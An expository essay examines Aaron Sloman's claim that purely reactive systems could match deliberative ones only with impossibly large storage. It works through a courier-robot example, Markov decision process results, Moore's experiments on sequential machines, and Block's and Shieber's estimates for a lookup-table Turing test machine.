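# What purely reactive systems can and cannot do

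## The claim and the terms it rests on

In a reactive system, conditions detected inside or outside the system directly trigger stored responses. A deliberative system constructs descriptions of possible actions or situations, compares them and chooses among them. A person who blinks at a puff of air is reacting, but one who weighs the train against the plane before buying a ticket is deliberating. Animals and machines can combine both kinds of mechanism, and researchers in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind disagree about how much of intelligent behaviour depends on deliberation.

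In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (2001) does not claim that deliberation provides any behavioural capability that purely reactive mechanisms could not provide in principle. He argues that getting the same behaviour by reactive means would have required a far longer period of evolution, in more varied circumstances, and a far larger brain to store all the evolved reactions. For a system with human-like abilities, he writes, the time and the brain size are "probably too large to fit into the physical universe".

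In this passage, Sloman does not estimate how many reactions a human-like animal would need or how much room each would take up. He writes that he has argued the point elsewhere, but cites nothing there. The paper, which he describes as a "position paper", grew out of a 1999 workshop talk and is mainly about emotion. The claim is one of nine lettered points in a sketch of the human mind. Two points earlier, he gives the closest thing to a relevant number when he says that evolution had only four billion years and one planet's biosphere in which to search for designs. He uses this to explain why brains should be partly modular, but does not return to it when he discusses what reactions would require.

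The phrase about varied circumstances presumably reflects how natural selection works. A reaction to floods can spread only in a population that experiences floods. A species that had to acquire each reaction separately would need ancestors that had lived through an enormous range of situations.

Three years later, in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) put the concession more firmly. He writes that a suitably evolved or trained system without deliberation can produce the behaviours of a deliberative one, though the deliberative system does so "more creatively" and with far less storage for special cases. He adds training to evolution as a way for a system to acquire reactions, and leaves out the earlier comparison with the size of the universe.

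Sloman's 2001 remark is aimed at unnamed advocates of purely reactive designs who, in his view, ignore what such designs would require. Showing that reactions suffice in principle, he writes, "proves nothing about what can work in practice". In the same paper, he classes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, which has several parallel pipelines running from sensing to action, as having only a reactive layer.

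### Three layers

Calling a system "purely" reactive makes sense only in contrast to what else a mind might contain. Sloman sorts the mechanisms of animals and robots into three layers. He thinks these layers evolved at different times and that, in adult humans, they all run at once with none in full control.

The reactive layer is the oldest. In it, a state detected by a sensor immediately triggers a response. The sensor may monitor the system's own interior, and the response may be an internal change instead of a movement. On this account, most organisms alive today have no other layer. Insects are the standard example. Termites build towers with air conditioning and nursery chambers, apparently through large collections of reactions alone. A fairly sophisticated insect might also have a global alarm, a fast pattern detector that receives signals from the whole system and can redirect all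 of it at once, for instance to freeze or flee. The alarm is also reactive, and it makes mistakes because there is no time for reasoning. How closely real insects fit this description is an open question. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, twice puts a question mark after the word "insects" when he offers them as animals without deliberation, and his argument about the resources deliberation requires does not depend on that example.

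Sloman describes the deliberative layer as doing "what if" reasoning. The system represents an absent situation (a future one, a past one, or the present as it might have been), evaluates it, and selects or rejects an action on that basis. Sloman thinks this requires a far more sophisticated long-term memory than reacting does, with generalisations abstract enough to apply to new cases, and a reusable short-term memory. Both requirements bear on the storage claim, because one generalisation can replace many stored reactions and the same short-term memory can hold one plan after another. He suggests that the layer began when a mutation copied a trainable associative memory, and that evolution gradually changed the copy's function from answering "how shall I react now" to answering "what would happen if". He calls this highly speculative.

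Sloman takes the term for the third layer, meta-management, from Luc Beaudoin, whose 1994 doctoral thesis analysed some of the requirements for it. A system with this layer can attend to its own processing, evaluate it and to some extent change it, as when someone notices that they have gone over the same plan four times and drops it. Sloman uses the layers chiefly to classify emotions. Being startled needs only reactions, apprehension also needs "what if" reasoning, and humiliation or infatuation involves losing the control over one's own attention that only meta-management provides. His concession about behaviour covers this layer too, since he does not say that self-monitoring produces any outward behaviour that reactions could not. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, a paper that treats intelligence as a property of information-processing architectures, still uses these terms,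 listing reactive and deliberative processing and meta-management among the properties that matter.

### A courier in a building of 25 rooms

A small example helps compare the two ways of producing behaviour. A courier robot works in a building of 25 rooms, laid out five by five. A doorway joins each room to each of its neighbours along the rows and columns, making 40 doorways. Every morning the staff lock some of the doors, and a board shows which are open. The robot receives the contents of the board wherever it is. It has to take a parcel from the post room in the south-west corner to an office in the north-east corner by the shortest open route.

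One version of the robot searches for a route. It stores a map, which lists the two rooms that each doorway connects. After reading the board, it removes the locked doorways from a working copy of the map. Then it marks the rooms it could reach in one move, the rooms it could reach in two, and so on, until it has marked the office or run out of rooms. If it has marked the office, it traces the route back to the start and goes through the first door on it. The robot doesn't move until the search is finished. Each mark represents a hypothetical situation in which the robot is standing in that room, and the program finds the shortest route by comparing these situations.

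The other version looks up its move in a stored list, which has one line for every board that could appear. Each line gives a first move: north, east, or stay put because no route exists. The robot finds the line for today's board and makes that move. To go beyond the next room, it needs a similar list for each room it might be in, giving the first move from there. Somebody has to fill in these lists beforehand, and could do so by running the search once for every combination of board and room, with a fixed rule for ties. The two robots would then take the same route for any given board, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them move.

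### What "reactive" can mean

The look-up courier is reactive in the narrowest sense, because its action depends only on its present input, here the board and the room it is in. A policy is any rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation the system can be in, and a policy that uses only the present input is called memoryless. If "reactive" meant only this, the concession in the 2001 paper would be wrong. Suppose the board hangs in the post room and the robot can see it only from there. Two rooms further on, its input includes its location but nothing about the doors ahead. The right move from that room is north on some mornings and east on others. A memoryless robot has to treat all those mornings alike, so a robot that can remember the board does better.

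A looser sense of the word lets the system carry internal state that its own reactions change. The courier might copy the board as it leaves the post room and let the copy trigger its later moves. It could also deliver the parcel with much less memory. If it sets off with the building's outer wall on its left and keeps to whatever wall is on its left, it needs to remember only which doorway it last came through. It will reach the opposite corner whenever an open route exists, though often by a longer route than the searching robot would take. Sloman intends this looser sense. His definition allows for internal sensors and internal responses, and he begins the paragraph containing the claim by saying that reactive systems can be very powerful, especially where internal reactions form chains and alter states that set off or modulate further reactions.

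A system could also use a table that stores a separate response for every possible history, meaning the whole sequence of inputs and actions up to the present. This would work for the courier whose board hangs in the post room, because its history includes the board it saw at the start, and the line for that history can contain the right move. The formal proof that reactive and deliberative systems are equivalent relies on a table of this kind. However, the number of lines multiplies with every step the robot takes.

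Allowing chains of internal reactions creates a difficulty for the claim about the universe. A digital processor detects a condition, which is the current instruction and the contents of its registers, and responds in a fixed way, usually by changing an internal state that then triggers the next response. The searching courier's program runs on such a device. Sloman accepts the parallel point about minds, writing that all three layers are "ultimately implemented in reactive mechanisms". But if everything made of reactive parts counted as purely reactive, then human beings would be purely reactive systems, and the claim that no such system's brain could fit into the universe would be false.

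The claim therefore holds only if "purely reactive" excludes constructing and comparing hypothetical situations, at any level of organisation. Sloman can draw the line there because he distinguishes physical machines from virtual machines, such as a chess program or a word processor. He holds that what happens in a virtual machine is real and has effects, even though lower-level mechanisms carry it out. For example, the searching courier's program compares routes even though none of its transistors does. On this reading, a reactive system may have a memory and long chains of internal reactions, as long as it does not use them to build descriptions of alternatives and choose among them.

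The claim also depends on what counts as building an alternative. By 2004 Sloman had met researchers who used "deliberative" for any component that evaluates two possible actions and selects one. That would include a simple neural network in which several responses compete and the most strongly activated one wins. He reserves the word for a mechanism that can consider and choose between alternative actions of several steps, using a formalism with compositional semantics. Such a formalism lets the system build new descriptions from parts, and the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole describes. He calls the competing network "proto-deliberative" and counts it as reactive. This boundary suits the question of storage, because the network can only pick among responses it already holds, whereas a system that composes descriptions can arrive at a plan that nobody stored in it. The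 boundary is harder to apply to a network whose internal states formed in training, because its wiring diagram does not show whether some of those states describe future moves.

The exclusion also leaves open how a reactive system stores its responses. Sloman writes of a brain large enough to hold "all the previously evolved reactive behaviours", which suggests a separate item for each. But the wall-following courier uses the same short rule on every board. It does not reproduce the searching robot's routes, but it shows that a system can be reactive without storing its responses case by case. The argument about brain size depends on both properties.

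### Actual and counterfactual behaviour

How much a reactive system has to store also depends on what counts as matching a deliberative one. Actual behaviour is what a system does over the one course of events that happens. Counterfactual behaviour is what it would have done had its inputs been different.

Suppose the courier works 250 days a year for 40 years and so sees at most 10,000 boards. A list of 10,000 lines, each with the full route for one board, is enough to reproduce everything the searching robot would have done in that time. But 40 doors, each open or locked, allow 2⁴⁰ boards, about 1.1 trillion, and the list covers fewer than one in 100 million of them. On any other board, the robot would have no route to follow. You couldn't tell this from its 40-year record, since by assumption no such board ever came up. Whoever wrote the list must also have known all 40 years of boards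 in advance.

Sloman is emphatic that no amount of observing an animal's actual behaviour can determine its architecture, because in principle infinitely many different architectures could produce any lifelong set of behaviours. He compares an animal with an inborn, automatic escape reaction to one that grasps what the threat implies and decides on that basis to flee. The two may run in exactly the same way on a given occasion. They might behave differently if the usual escape route were blocked, but that difference remains counterfactual until the route is actually blocked.

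The claim about the universe has to concern counterfactual behaviour, meaning what a creature would do if events went differently, because a script that matched one actual life would take little storage. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. At a generous 10 kilobytes of muscle commands per second, the complete script would take about 25 terabytes, which fits on a couple of hard disks. A creature following it would behave perfectly as long as events matched the script, but if an expected visitor failed to arrive, it would carry on its side of the conversation anyway. Natural selection can only favour animals that respond well to whatever happens, because it cannot copy a script from the future.

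That still leaves open how much counterfactual behaviour a match requires. If the staff of the courier's building only lock whole corridors, most of the 1.1 trillion boards will never appear, and a robot without lines for them will do its work just as well. But the 2001 paper uses the word "capabilities", and matching those requires more than matching the behaviour of one life. Sloman does not say whether a purely reactive human would need a response ready for every input that physics permits, or only for inputs that a creature living among other people on this planet might plausibly meet.

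## Why a reactive system can in principle match any behaviour

A reactive system can in principle match a deliberative system's response to every input it could receive, however unlikely, as long as the set of possible inputs is finite and the run has a maximum length. To prove this, one writes down all the deliberative system's responses in advance.

### Writing an agent down as a list

Take any agent that receives one input from a finite set and performs one action from a finite set at each step, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Its history at any moment is everything it has received and done so far, ending with the present input. Since there are finitely many inputs, actions and steps, there are finitely many possible histories.

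We can put a copy of the agent in its starting condition, run it through one history, and record the action it performs at the end. Repeating this for every history produces a list that pairs each history with an action. For a deterministic agent that has two possible inputs and runs for three steps, the list needs 14 lines: two for the first step, four for the second and eight for the third.

A second system stores this list and keeps a record of its history. At each step it adds the new input to the record, finds the matching line and performs the action listed there. It receives the same first input as the original agent, so it takes the same first action. If the two have acted identically up to some later step, their surroundings have had the same actions to respond to, so the next input is the same, and so is the next action. The two systems therefore match to the end of the run in any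 surroundings. This holds however the original agent chose its actions, even if it compared many plans.

If an agent acts partly at random, each line of the list gives a probability for every action, and the copying system chooses its action with those probabilities. At each step of a run, there is some probability that the surroundings supply a particular input after the history so far, and some probability that the agent responds with a particular action. The probability of the complete run is the product of all these probabilities. The surroundings behave the same way for both systems, and the list copies the original agent's probabilities, so every possible run is exactly as likely with the list as with the original.

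For this to work, the history must include the agent's own past actions. Suppose a security robot tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to circle the building clockwise or anticlockwise all night, and its input is the same at every corner. If the lines of its list recorded only inputs, each direction would have a probability of one half at every corner, and the robot would wander back and forth. With full histories, the line for a night that began clockwise gives clockwise a probability of 1.

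The copying system stores its history, but it never describes or compares alternatives, so it counts as reactive in Sloman's sense. The philosopher Ned Block based a thought experiment about conversation on a table of this kind.

### Machines with finitely many states

The list of histories covers only a run of limited length. An agent that may run indefinitely needs a different construction, which works if the agent has finitely many internal states. An internal state is the complete condition of the agent's memory between one step and the next. Together with the new input, it determines what the agent does and which state it enters. With *n* states and *m* possible inputs, a table of *n* × *m* lines, each giving an action and a next state, describes the agent completely. Computer scientists call such a device a finite-state machine. Every digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is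 one, since *b* bits have only 2ᵇ possible settings. Patrick Suppes's theorem about what conditioning can produce also concerns machines of this kind.

How much this helps the case for reactive systems depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one tick of the searching courier's processor, the table reproduces every stage of the search, and a device that follows it is the same deliberative robot described differently. If a step instead lasts from when the robot enters a room until it leaves, the whole search happens within one step. The table then contains only the result, so a device that follows it goes straight from the board to the door without searching.

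A finite-state machine consists of its whole table, including the lines it never uses. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) uses this point to reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical object implements every such machine. Putnam's example was a machine that takes no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's physical condition differs slightly in each minute between 12:00 and 12:07. If we label its condition in the first minute A, in the second B, and keep alternating, the rock goes through the required sequence.

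Chalmers objects that this reproduces only a trace, meaning the states a machine passes through on one run. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go on to a condition labelled B whenever it was in one labelled A, however it had got there. The same would have to hold for every other line of the table, including those not used in that run.

Even with this requirement, Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state machine that takes no inputs. The clock is a part that reliably runs through a fixed sequence, and the dial is a part that stays at whatever setting someone chooses. A machine without inputs can follow only one sequence of states from each starting state, so the clock can step through that sequence, and the dial selects which sequence it is. The courier, however, has to do different things from the same starting state depending on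 the board, so a single sequence cannot cover all its behaviour.

### When the present input is enough

A reactive system can do as well as any other system, even one with memory, when the task is a fully observed Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the world is in one of finitely many states, and the agent chooses among finitely many actions. The current state *s* and the action *a* determine the expected reward, R(*s*, *a*), and the probability of each next state, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. The process is fully observed if the agent's input at each step is the state itself. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

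For every such process there is a memoryless policy, with no randomness in it, that is optimal from every starting state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), take this known result as their point of departure. The proof uses an equation for the value V(*s*) of being in each state:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′) ]

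The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The equation has exactly one solution, because inserting a guess for V on the right-hand side yields a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times that of the old one. A policy that chooses, in each state, an action that attains the maximum has expected total reward V(*s*) from *s*. A policy that uses the whole history cannot beat this. Each action it takes is worth at most the maximum, so for any *n*, its expected total reward can exceed V(*s*) only through rewards that come after step *n*. Those rewards carry a factor of γⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

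The courier that can always see the board faces a process of this kind, with the room and the board together as the state. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ = 0.9. A delivery on the eighth move, the earliest possible, is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and one on the tenth move is worth about 0.39. The best policy therefore takes the shortest open route, and the look-up courier's list is such a policy.

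In a fully observed process, a planner cannot earn more reward on average than the best memoryless table, however many moves ahead it looks. But matching a planner's reward is a weaker result than matching its behaviour. A deliberative courier robot might avoid a corridor where it once got stuck, and the optimal table would earn at least as much reward without reproducing that habit. The table is also optimal for only one set of rewards. If the parcel has to go to a different office, the robot needs a different table, unless the destination is part of the state.

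The theorem also guarantees only that the best table exists. Finding the actions that attain the maximum still requires comparing alternatives in advance or a process such as evolution or training. Full observation is the most demanding condition, because the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. Treating the entire history as the state always satisfies this condition, but the "memoryless" table is then the list of histories again.

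### Rooms that look alike

When an agent's inputs do not fully reveal the state, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The courier robot whose board hangs in the post room faces such a problem. Suppose that in a room further on, exactly one of two doors, north or east, is open each morning, and that it is the north door on two mornings in three. Trying a locked door uses up one attempt and leaves the robot's input unchanged. A robot that remembers the board gets through at the first attempt. A memoryless robot that always tries north gets through on two mornings in three and on the others keeps trying the locked door forever.

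Choosing at random lets the memoryless robot escape this trap. If it tries north with probability *q* each time, it needs an average of 1/*q* attempts when north is open and 1/(1 − *q*) when east is open. The overall average is (2/3)/*q* + (1/3)/(1 − *q*) attempts. This is lowest when *q* is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which gives about 1.94 attempts, nearly twice what the robot with a memory needs. A stored table can only approximate 2 − √2, because its decimal expansion is endless, but the approximation can be as close as one likes.

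Singh and colleagues use a smaller example to prove that there is no limit to how much an agent can lose in this way. There are two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R in one state earns −R in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that could tell the states apart would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that always performs the same action earns 1 at most once and then −1 at every step, for a total of −8 at best. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step earns 0 on average. An agent that alternates between the two actions earns at least 8, because it can only go wrong on the first step. The gaps between these totals grow in proportion to R.

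Alternating requires one bit of memory, to record which action came last. Singh and colleagues excluded memory because they wanted to study learning without it. Sloman's definition of a reactive system allows memory, since each reaction can flip an internal switch that selects the next reaction. The example therefore counts against memoryless policies but not against Sloman's concession about reactive systems.

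The same paper shows that partial observation makes it unclear what "optimal" means. In a fully observed process, one policy is best from every state. But the paper describes a partially observed process with four states and three distinguishable inputs in which making one action more likely improves the agent's prospects at one input and worsens them at another, so no memoryless policy is best at both.

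They chose these examples to show how much a memoryless policy can lose. In 1994 Michael Littman measured the loss on a less contrived task, a nine-by-six grid with obstacles in which a robot sees only the eight squares around it. Loch and Singh (1998) returned to his grid in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* and reported his results with their own. Only 30 inputs occur in the grid, and with four possible moves for each there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ memoryless policies. Littman used a search method guaranteed to find the best one. Added up over all 46 starting squares, that policy takes 416 moves to reach the goal, compared with 404 for a robot that always knows its position, a loss of about 3%. In the square just left of the goal, however, the policy moves away from the goal because two other squares look alike.

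On another grid, which Loch and Singh took from Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell, the loss is much greater. It has 11 squares, including a goal worth +1 and, directly below it, a penalty square worth −1. The robot senses only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right, and it sometimes slips sideways. Three squares produce the same input. Moving east from one of them would take the robot into the penalty square, so the best memoryless policy moves north in all three. As a result, the robot keeps bumping into a wall in the upper left corner until it slips.

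Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 memoryless policies for this grid and found that the best earns 0.024 per move. Two earlier methods that keep an estimate of the robot's position earn 0.111 and 0.12. A policy that uses only the present and previous inputs earns 0.112, and remembering one more input adds nothing. On this grid, then, a reactive system with a very small memory does almost as well as the better of the two methods that estimate position.

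A system with memory can do worse than one without if its policy is poor. In a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors, Loch and Singh's memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. The most successful memory-based policy that Littman and colleagues had computed for the same office reached it in 58.6%, though typically in fewer steps. The memory-based policies were approximations, so the comparison mainly shows how hard it is to compute a good policy with memory.

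Good memoryless policies can also be hard to find. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) still starts from this result and contrasts it with the general problem, where the policy may use the whole history. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Finding a good policy can remain hard when the agent has a small, fixed memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether such an agent can reach a goal with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. These results describe the worst cases, but on Littman's grid, Loch and Singh's learning program found the 416-move policy by trial and error.

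### Where the equivalence stops

The list of histories requires a finite set of inputs, but cameras and ears respond to continuous quantities. In practice, every sensor has limited resolution and some noise, so one line in the list can cover all the inputs that the original agent could not tell apart. Only an agent that responded to the exact value of a continuous quantity would need infinitely many lines.

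The list also requires a limit on the length of the run. An animal's lifespan provides one, but some tasks have no fixed size, such as checking whether the opening and closing brackets in a row all match. No machine with a fixed number of states, *n*, can do this correctly for every row. If it reads rows of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* opening brackets in separate trials, two of these *n* + 1 rows, with *i* and *j* brackets, must leave it in the same state. If *i* closing brackets are then added to each, the brackets all match in the first row but not in the second. The machine reads the same closing brackets from the same state, so it gives the same answer for both rows and is wrong about one of them.

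If the brackets never nest deeper than *d*, a machine with *d* + 2 states is enough. It needs one state for each number of open brackets from 0 to *d*, and one for rows that already contain an error.

The proof applies to deliberative systems too. A laptop and a human brain both have finite memories, so both will fail at some depth unless they can use an outside store such as paper. A few fixed reactions can handle any depth if they can add marks to a tally of unlimited length and erase them. The task requires a store that can grow, but it does not require planning. If the limit on depth rises, the tally needs only more room, whereas a table with a separate line for every row of brackets needs new lines.

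Two systems that match step for step may still take different amounts of time over each step. The searching courier might pause for a second before it sets off, and a look-up courier could imitate this by storing a delay with each move. Making a very large table fast enough is harder, because the response has to travel from where its line is stored to the motors. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so a table many times wider than the planet would probably be too slow for conversation unless it could fetch the likely lines in advance.

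The match also covers only the inputs and actions on the list. Two couriers that make identical moves may still differ in weight, temperature and power consumption, so anyone who measures these or opens the casing may be able to tell them apart.

### What outside tests can establish

An observer who cannot see inside a machine can only choose a sequence of inputs and watch the outputs. The mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much such an observer can learn in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His machines have finitely many states and involve no chance. The experimenter may have several copies of the machine that start in the same state.

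Moore proved that no finite set of tests can identify a machine if nothing limits the number of states it might have. For any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine gives the same outputs in those tests but behaves differently in a further one. Such a machine is easy to construct by adding a counter to the original, so that it behaves as before for the first *k* inputs, where *k* is the length of the longest test, and differently afterwards. The new machine needs roughly *k* times as many states, and the experimenter has no grounds for ruling that out.

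An experimenter who knows that the machine has at most *n* states can work out how it would respond to any inputs by trying every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs, each on a fresh copy. This works because if two machines within this limit ever respond differently, some sequence of at most that length will show it. The number of tests can be very large. With two possible inputs and a limit of ten states, there are 2¹⁹ sequences, or 524,288. Moore illustrated the problem with a machine like a combination lock, whose output changes only after the one correct sequence.

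The experimenter needs fresh copies because every test changes the machine's state. Moore described a machine in which each pair of starting states has a test that tells them apart, but no single test on one copy can always reveal its starting state. A test that separates one pair can destroy the information needed to separate another. A psychologist studying a particular person has only one copy and cannot return that person to their starting state.

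Even someone who knew all of a machine's responses would not know its internal organisation. One can always add a duplicate of some state, and no sequence of inputs will expose it. Similarly, no external test can distinguish a table from a search program that gives the same response to every input.

Sloman remarks that infinitely many architectures could produce any lifelong set of behaviours, so an observer cannot identify a creature's architecture from its behaviour alone. Over one life, the observer sees responses to only one sequence of inputs, and even a complete set of responses would not show whether the creature searches for its actions or looks them up.

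Sloman adds that the architecture behind a given set of behaviours might be an unintelligible tangle with no separate modules. He doesn't expect looking inside to settle the matter quickly. He compares the task to reconstructing the design of a large old program from its compiled code, and points out that we may not even know whether neurons or molecules do most of the brain's information processing.

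Knowing how much a device can store narrows the possibilities, as in Moore's theorem. Suppose a courier handles every board correctly in a long series of randomly chosen tests, and its memory has room for only a few thousand lines. The observer can then be confident that it does not have a separate line for each board. The storage limit by itself rules out only this case-by-case table, since a short reactive rule might fit in the same space. Sloman also uses resource limits to narrow the possibilities, asking which architectures could have evolved and could run on a brain's supply of time, memory and energy. He counts introspection as evidence too, including his knowledge that he compared ways of travelling to a conference before buying tickets. He regards the resulting theories as conjectures, some better supported than others.

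## How large a table counterfactual behaviour needs

### A recording and a tree

Suppose a creature lives for 100 steps and receives one of ten possible inputs at each step. A machine needs 100 table entries, one action for each step, to replay the creature's actual life. To act as the creature would have acted in any possible life, it needs an entry for every sequence of inputs that could have arrived by each step. There are 10 such sequences at the first step, 100 at the second and 10¹⁰⁰ at the last, for a total of about 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

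These entries form a tree that splits into ten branches at every step. If the life lasts 200 steps instead of 100, the recording doubles in length, but the tree grows to about 10²⁰⁰ entries. Ten times as much storage extends the tree by only one step.

A record of the inputs that have actually arrived takes little space by comparison, because it grows by only one entry at each step. Chalmers uses such a record in his reply to another of Putnam's claims. Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement a machine that takes inputs, since it doesn't respond to them in the right way. But he held that any object with the right responses implements the machine, whatever goes on inside it. Chalmers objects that Putnam's argument again covers only one run, but shows that the claim is nearly right for simple finite-state machines. An object with the right responses does implement such a machine if it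 also has a dial and a record of its inputs. The record puts the object in a different condition after every sequence of inputs, so we can label each condition with the state the machine would have reached.

Chalmers concludes that simple finite-state machines are too coarse to describe a mind, and turns to machines whose states have several parts, as a brain has neurons. In such a machine, the next state of each part can depend on the current states of all the others. An object that imitated the machine by keeping records would have to copy the records of all its parts into every part at each step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers remarks that the object would soon be larger than the known universe. With as many parts as a brain has, it would reach that size in a fraction of a second.

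A table that imitates a machine's internal organisation grows this large because the machine has many interacting parts. If the table only has to match outward behaviour, it still becomes too large to fit in the universe, because it needs entries for so many possible inputs.

### The courier's list

The courier robot's table grows very fast even though its whole input arrives at once. A square building with *n* rooms along each side has 2*n*(*n* − 1) doorways, and each extra doorway doubles the number of possible boards. With the start and the destination fixed in opposite corners, each line of the look-up robot's list needs two bits to encode one of three possible first moves. The robot can read the doors as the digits of a binary number and go to the line with that number, so the list doesn't have to contain the boards.

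| Building | Doorways | Possible boards | Bits in the list of first moves | Bits in the searching robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 400 |
| 10 × 10 | 180 | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁵⁴ | 2,520 |
| 15 × 15 | 420 | 2.7 × 10¹²⁶ | 5.4 × 10¹²⁶ | 6,720 |

The list for the smallest building takes up 275 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard disk. The robot would need 600 such lists to be ready for every combination of starting room and destination. Adding ten doorways would increase the storage even more.

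Nobody could build the list for the 10 × 10 building. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it would fill a ball about 900 million kilometres in radius, larger than the orbit of Jupiter. A solid ball of that size would collapse into a black hole. The searching robot handles the same building with a map of 315 bytes, plus a few kilobytes for its program and its marks.

### What the universe could hold

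A physical system that can be in 2ᵇ distinguishable states can store *b* bits. Entropy is a measure of the number of states, so a system's maximum entropy sets a limit on its memory. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2002) calculates this limit for the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us. Its entropy would be greatest if all its matter turned into radiation. From the density of matter and the age of the universe, Lloyd calculates that this radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, using every degree of freedom of every particle. He puts the memory of all the computers in the world in 2001 at no more than about 10²¹ bits.

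Lloyd's larger estimate includes information that gravity might store. It rests on the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region to roughly the region's surface area divided by the square of the Planck length (about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important). Black holes reach this limit. For the visible universe, the limit is about 10¹²⁰ bits. Lloyd cautions that an exact figure has to wait for a full quantum theory of gravity.

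The list for the 10 × 10 building would fit within both limits, although no engineer could make it. A 13 × 13 building has 312 doorways, and its list would exceed 10⁹⁰ bits. The list for the 15 × 15 building would exceed even the gravitational limit, by a factor of about five million. Lloyd also estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, which is fewer than one for each line of that list, so nobody could have filled it in.

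Even large errors in these estimates would make little difference. If the universe could store a thousand times as much as Lloyd estimates, the courier's list could cover only about ten more doorways.

### Seconds of conversation

Human conversation has far more possible inputs than a building with 420 doors. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that converses for up to an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down one sensible reply for each point in each possible conversation, such as the reply Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine would pass a Turing test of up to an hour, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and must decide whether that partner is a person or a machine.

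Computer scientist Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) describes the stored replies as a tree. Only the judge's messages create branches, because the machine has a single reply to each. McDermott's version also stores when each character of a reply should appear, so that the machine pauses longer over a hard sum than an easy one. He limits the judge to 500 characters per message.

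Such a tree could not cover even every possible first message from the judge. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per character. At that rate, there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters. An opening message of 500 characters could take about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ forms, and the machine needs a reply to each. That is far more than the number of bits in the universe, even on Lloyd's larger estimate.

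In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) asked how long a machine of this kind could keep a conversation going if it used the entire universe for storage. He assumed that a cube one Planck length across could hold one bit, which is far more than the holographic principle allows. The universe could then store 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁶⁴, the machine would run out of stored replies after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say at 200 words per minute. Shieber also considered a capacity a thousand orders of magnitude larger. With 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would last for about 800 words, or four minutes.

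Shieber refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). At five bits per word and 200 words per minute, speech carries 16.7 bits per second. If the machine's store is a ball of radius *r*, the longest conversation it can support is

*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / β

where α*r*³ is the number of bits in the store and β is the 16.7 bits per second. For a radius of 6.9 billion light-years, half the distance light could have covered since the Big Bang, *t* comes to 36.6 seconds. A radius ten times as large adds 0.6 seconds.

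A reply also has to reach the judge before the conversation ends. In a conversation of 36.6 seconds, the machine cannot use anything stored more than 36.6 light-seconds away. But a ball of that radius can hold a table for only 27.2 seconds of conversation, so anything stored more than 27.2 light-seconds away is out of reach too. Repeating the calculation leads to a limit of 27.1 seconds, or 26.9 if a signal has to travel to the edge of the ball and back. As Shieber points out, the argument then no longer depends on the age or size of the universe.

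Smaller stores allow conversations almost as long, because the length grows with the logarithm of the storage. Shieber finds that a ball the size of the Earth could store enough for 25.2 seconds of conversation, and one with a radius of a mile enough for 23.1 seconds, if each held one bit in every Planck-sized volume. Limiting the storage by surface area, as the holographic principle requires, lowers the maximum to about 18 seconds. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the ball with a one-mile radius could store enough for 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

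Most of Shieber's assumptions favour the machine. His formula allows only one bit for each possible conversation, and if each took 1,000 bits, the conversation would be 0.6 seconds shorter. He also uses one bit per character, although a later study he cites gives an upper bound of 1.75. At that rate, the universe-sized store would cover 21 seconds of conversation instead of 36.6. One assumption works against the machine, because the formula treats the judge as talking the whole time, but the machine's own replies add no branches. If the two talk equally long, the conversation can last about twice as long.

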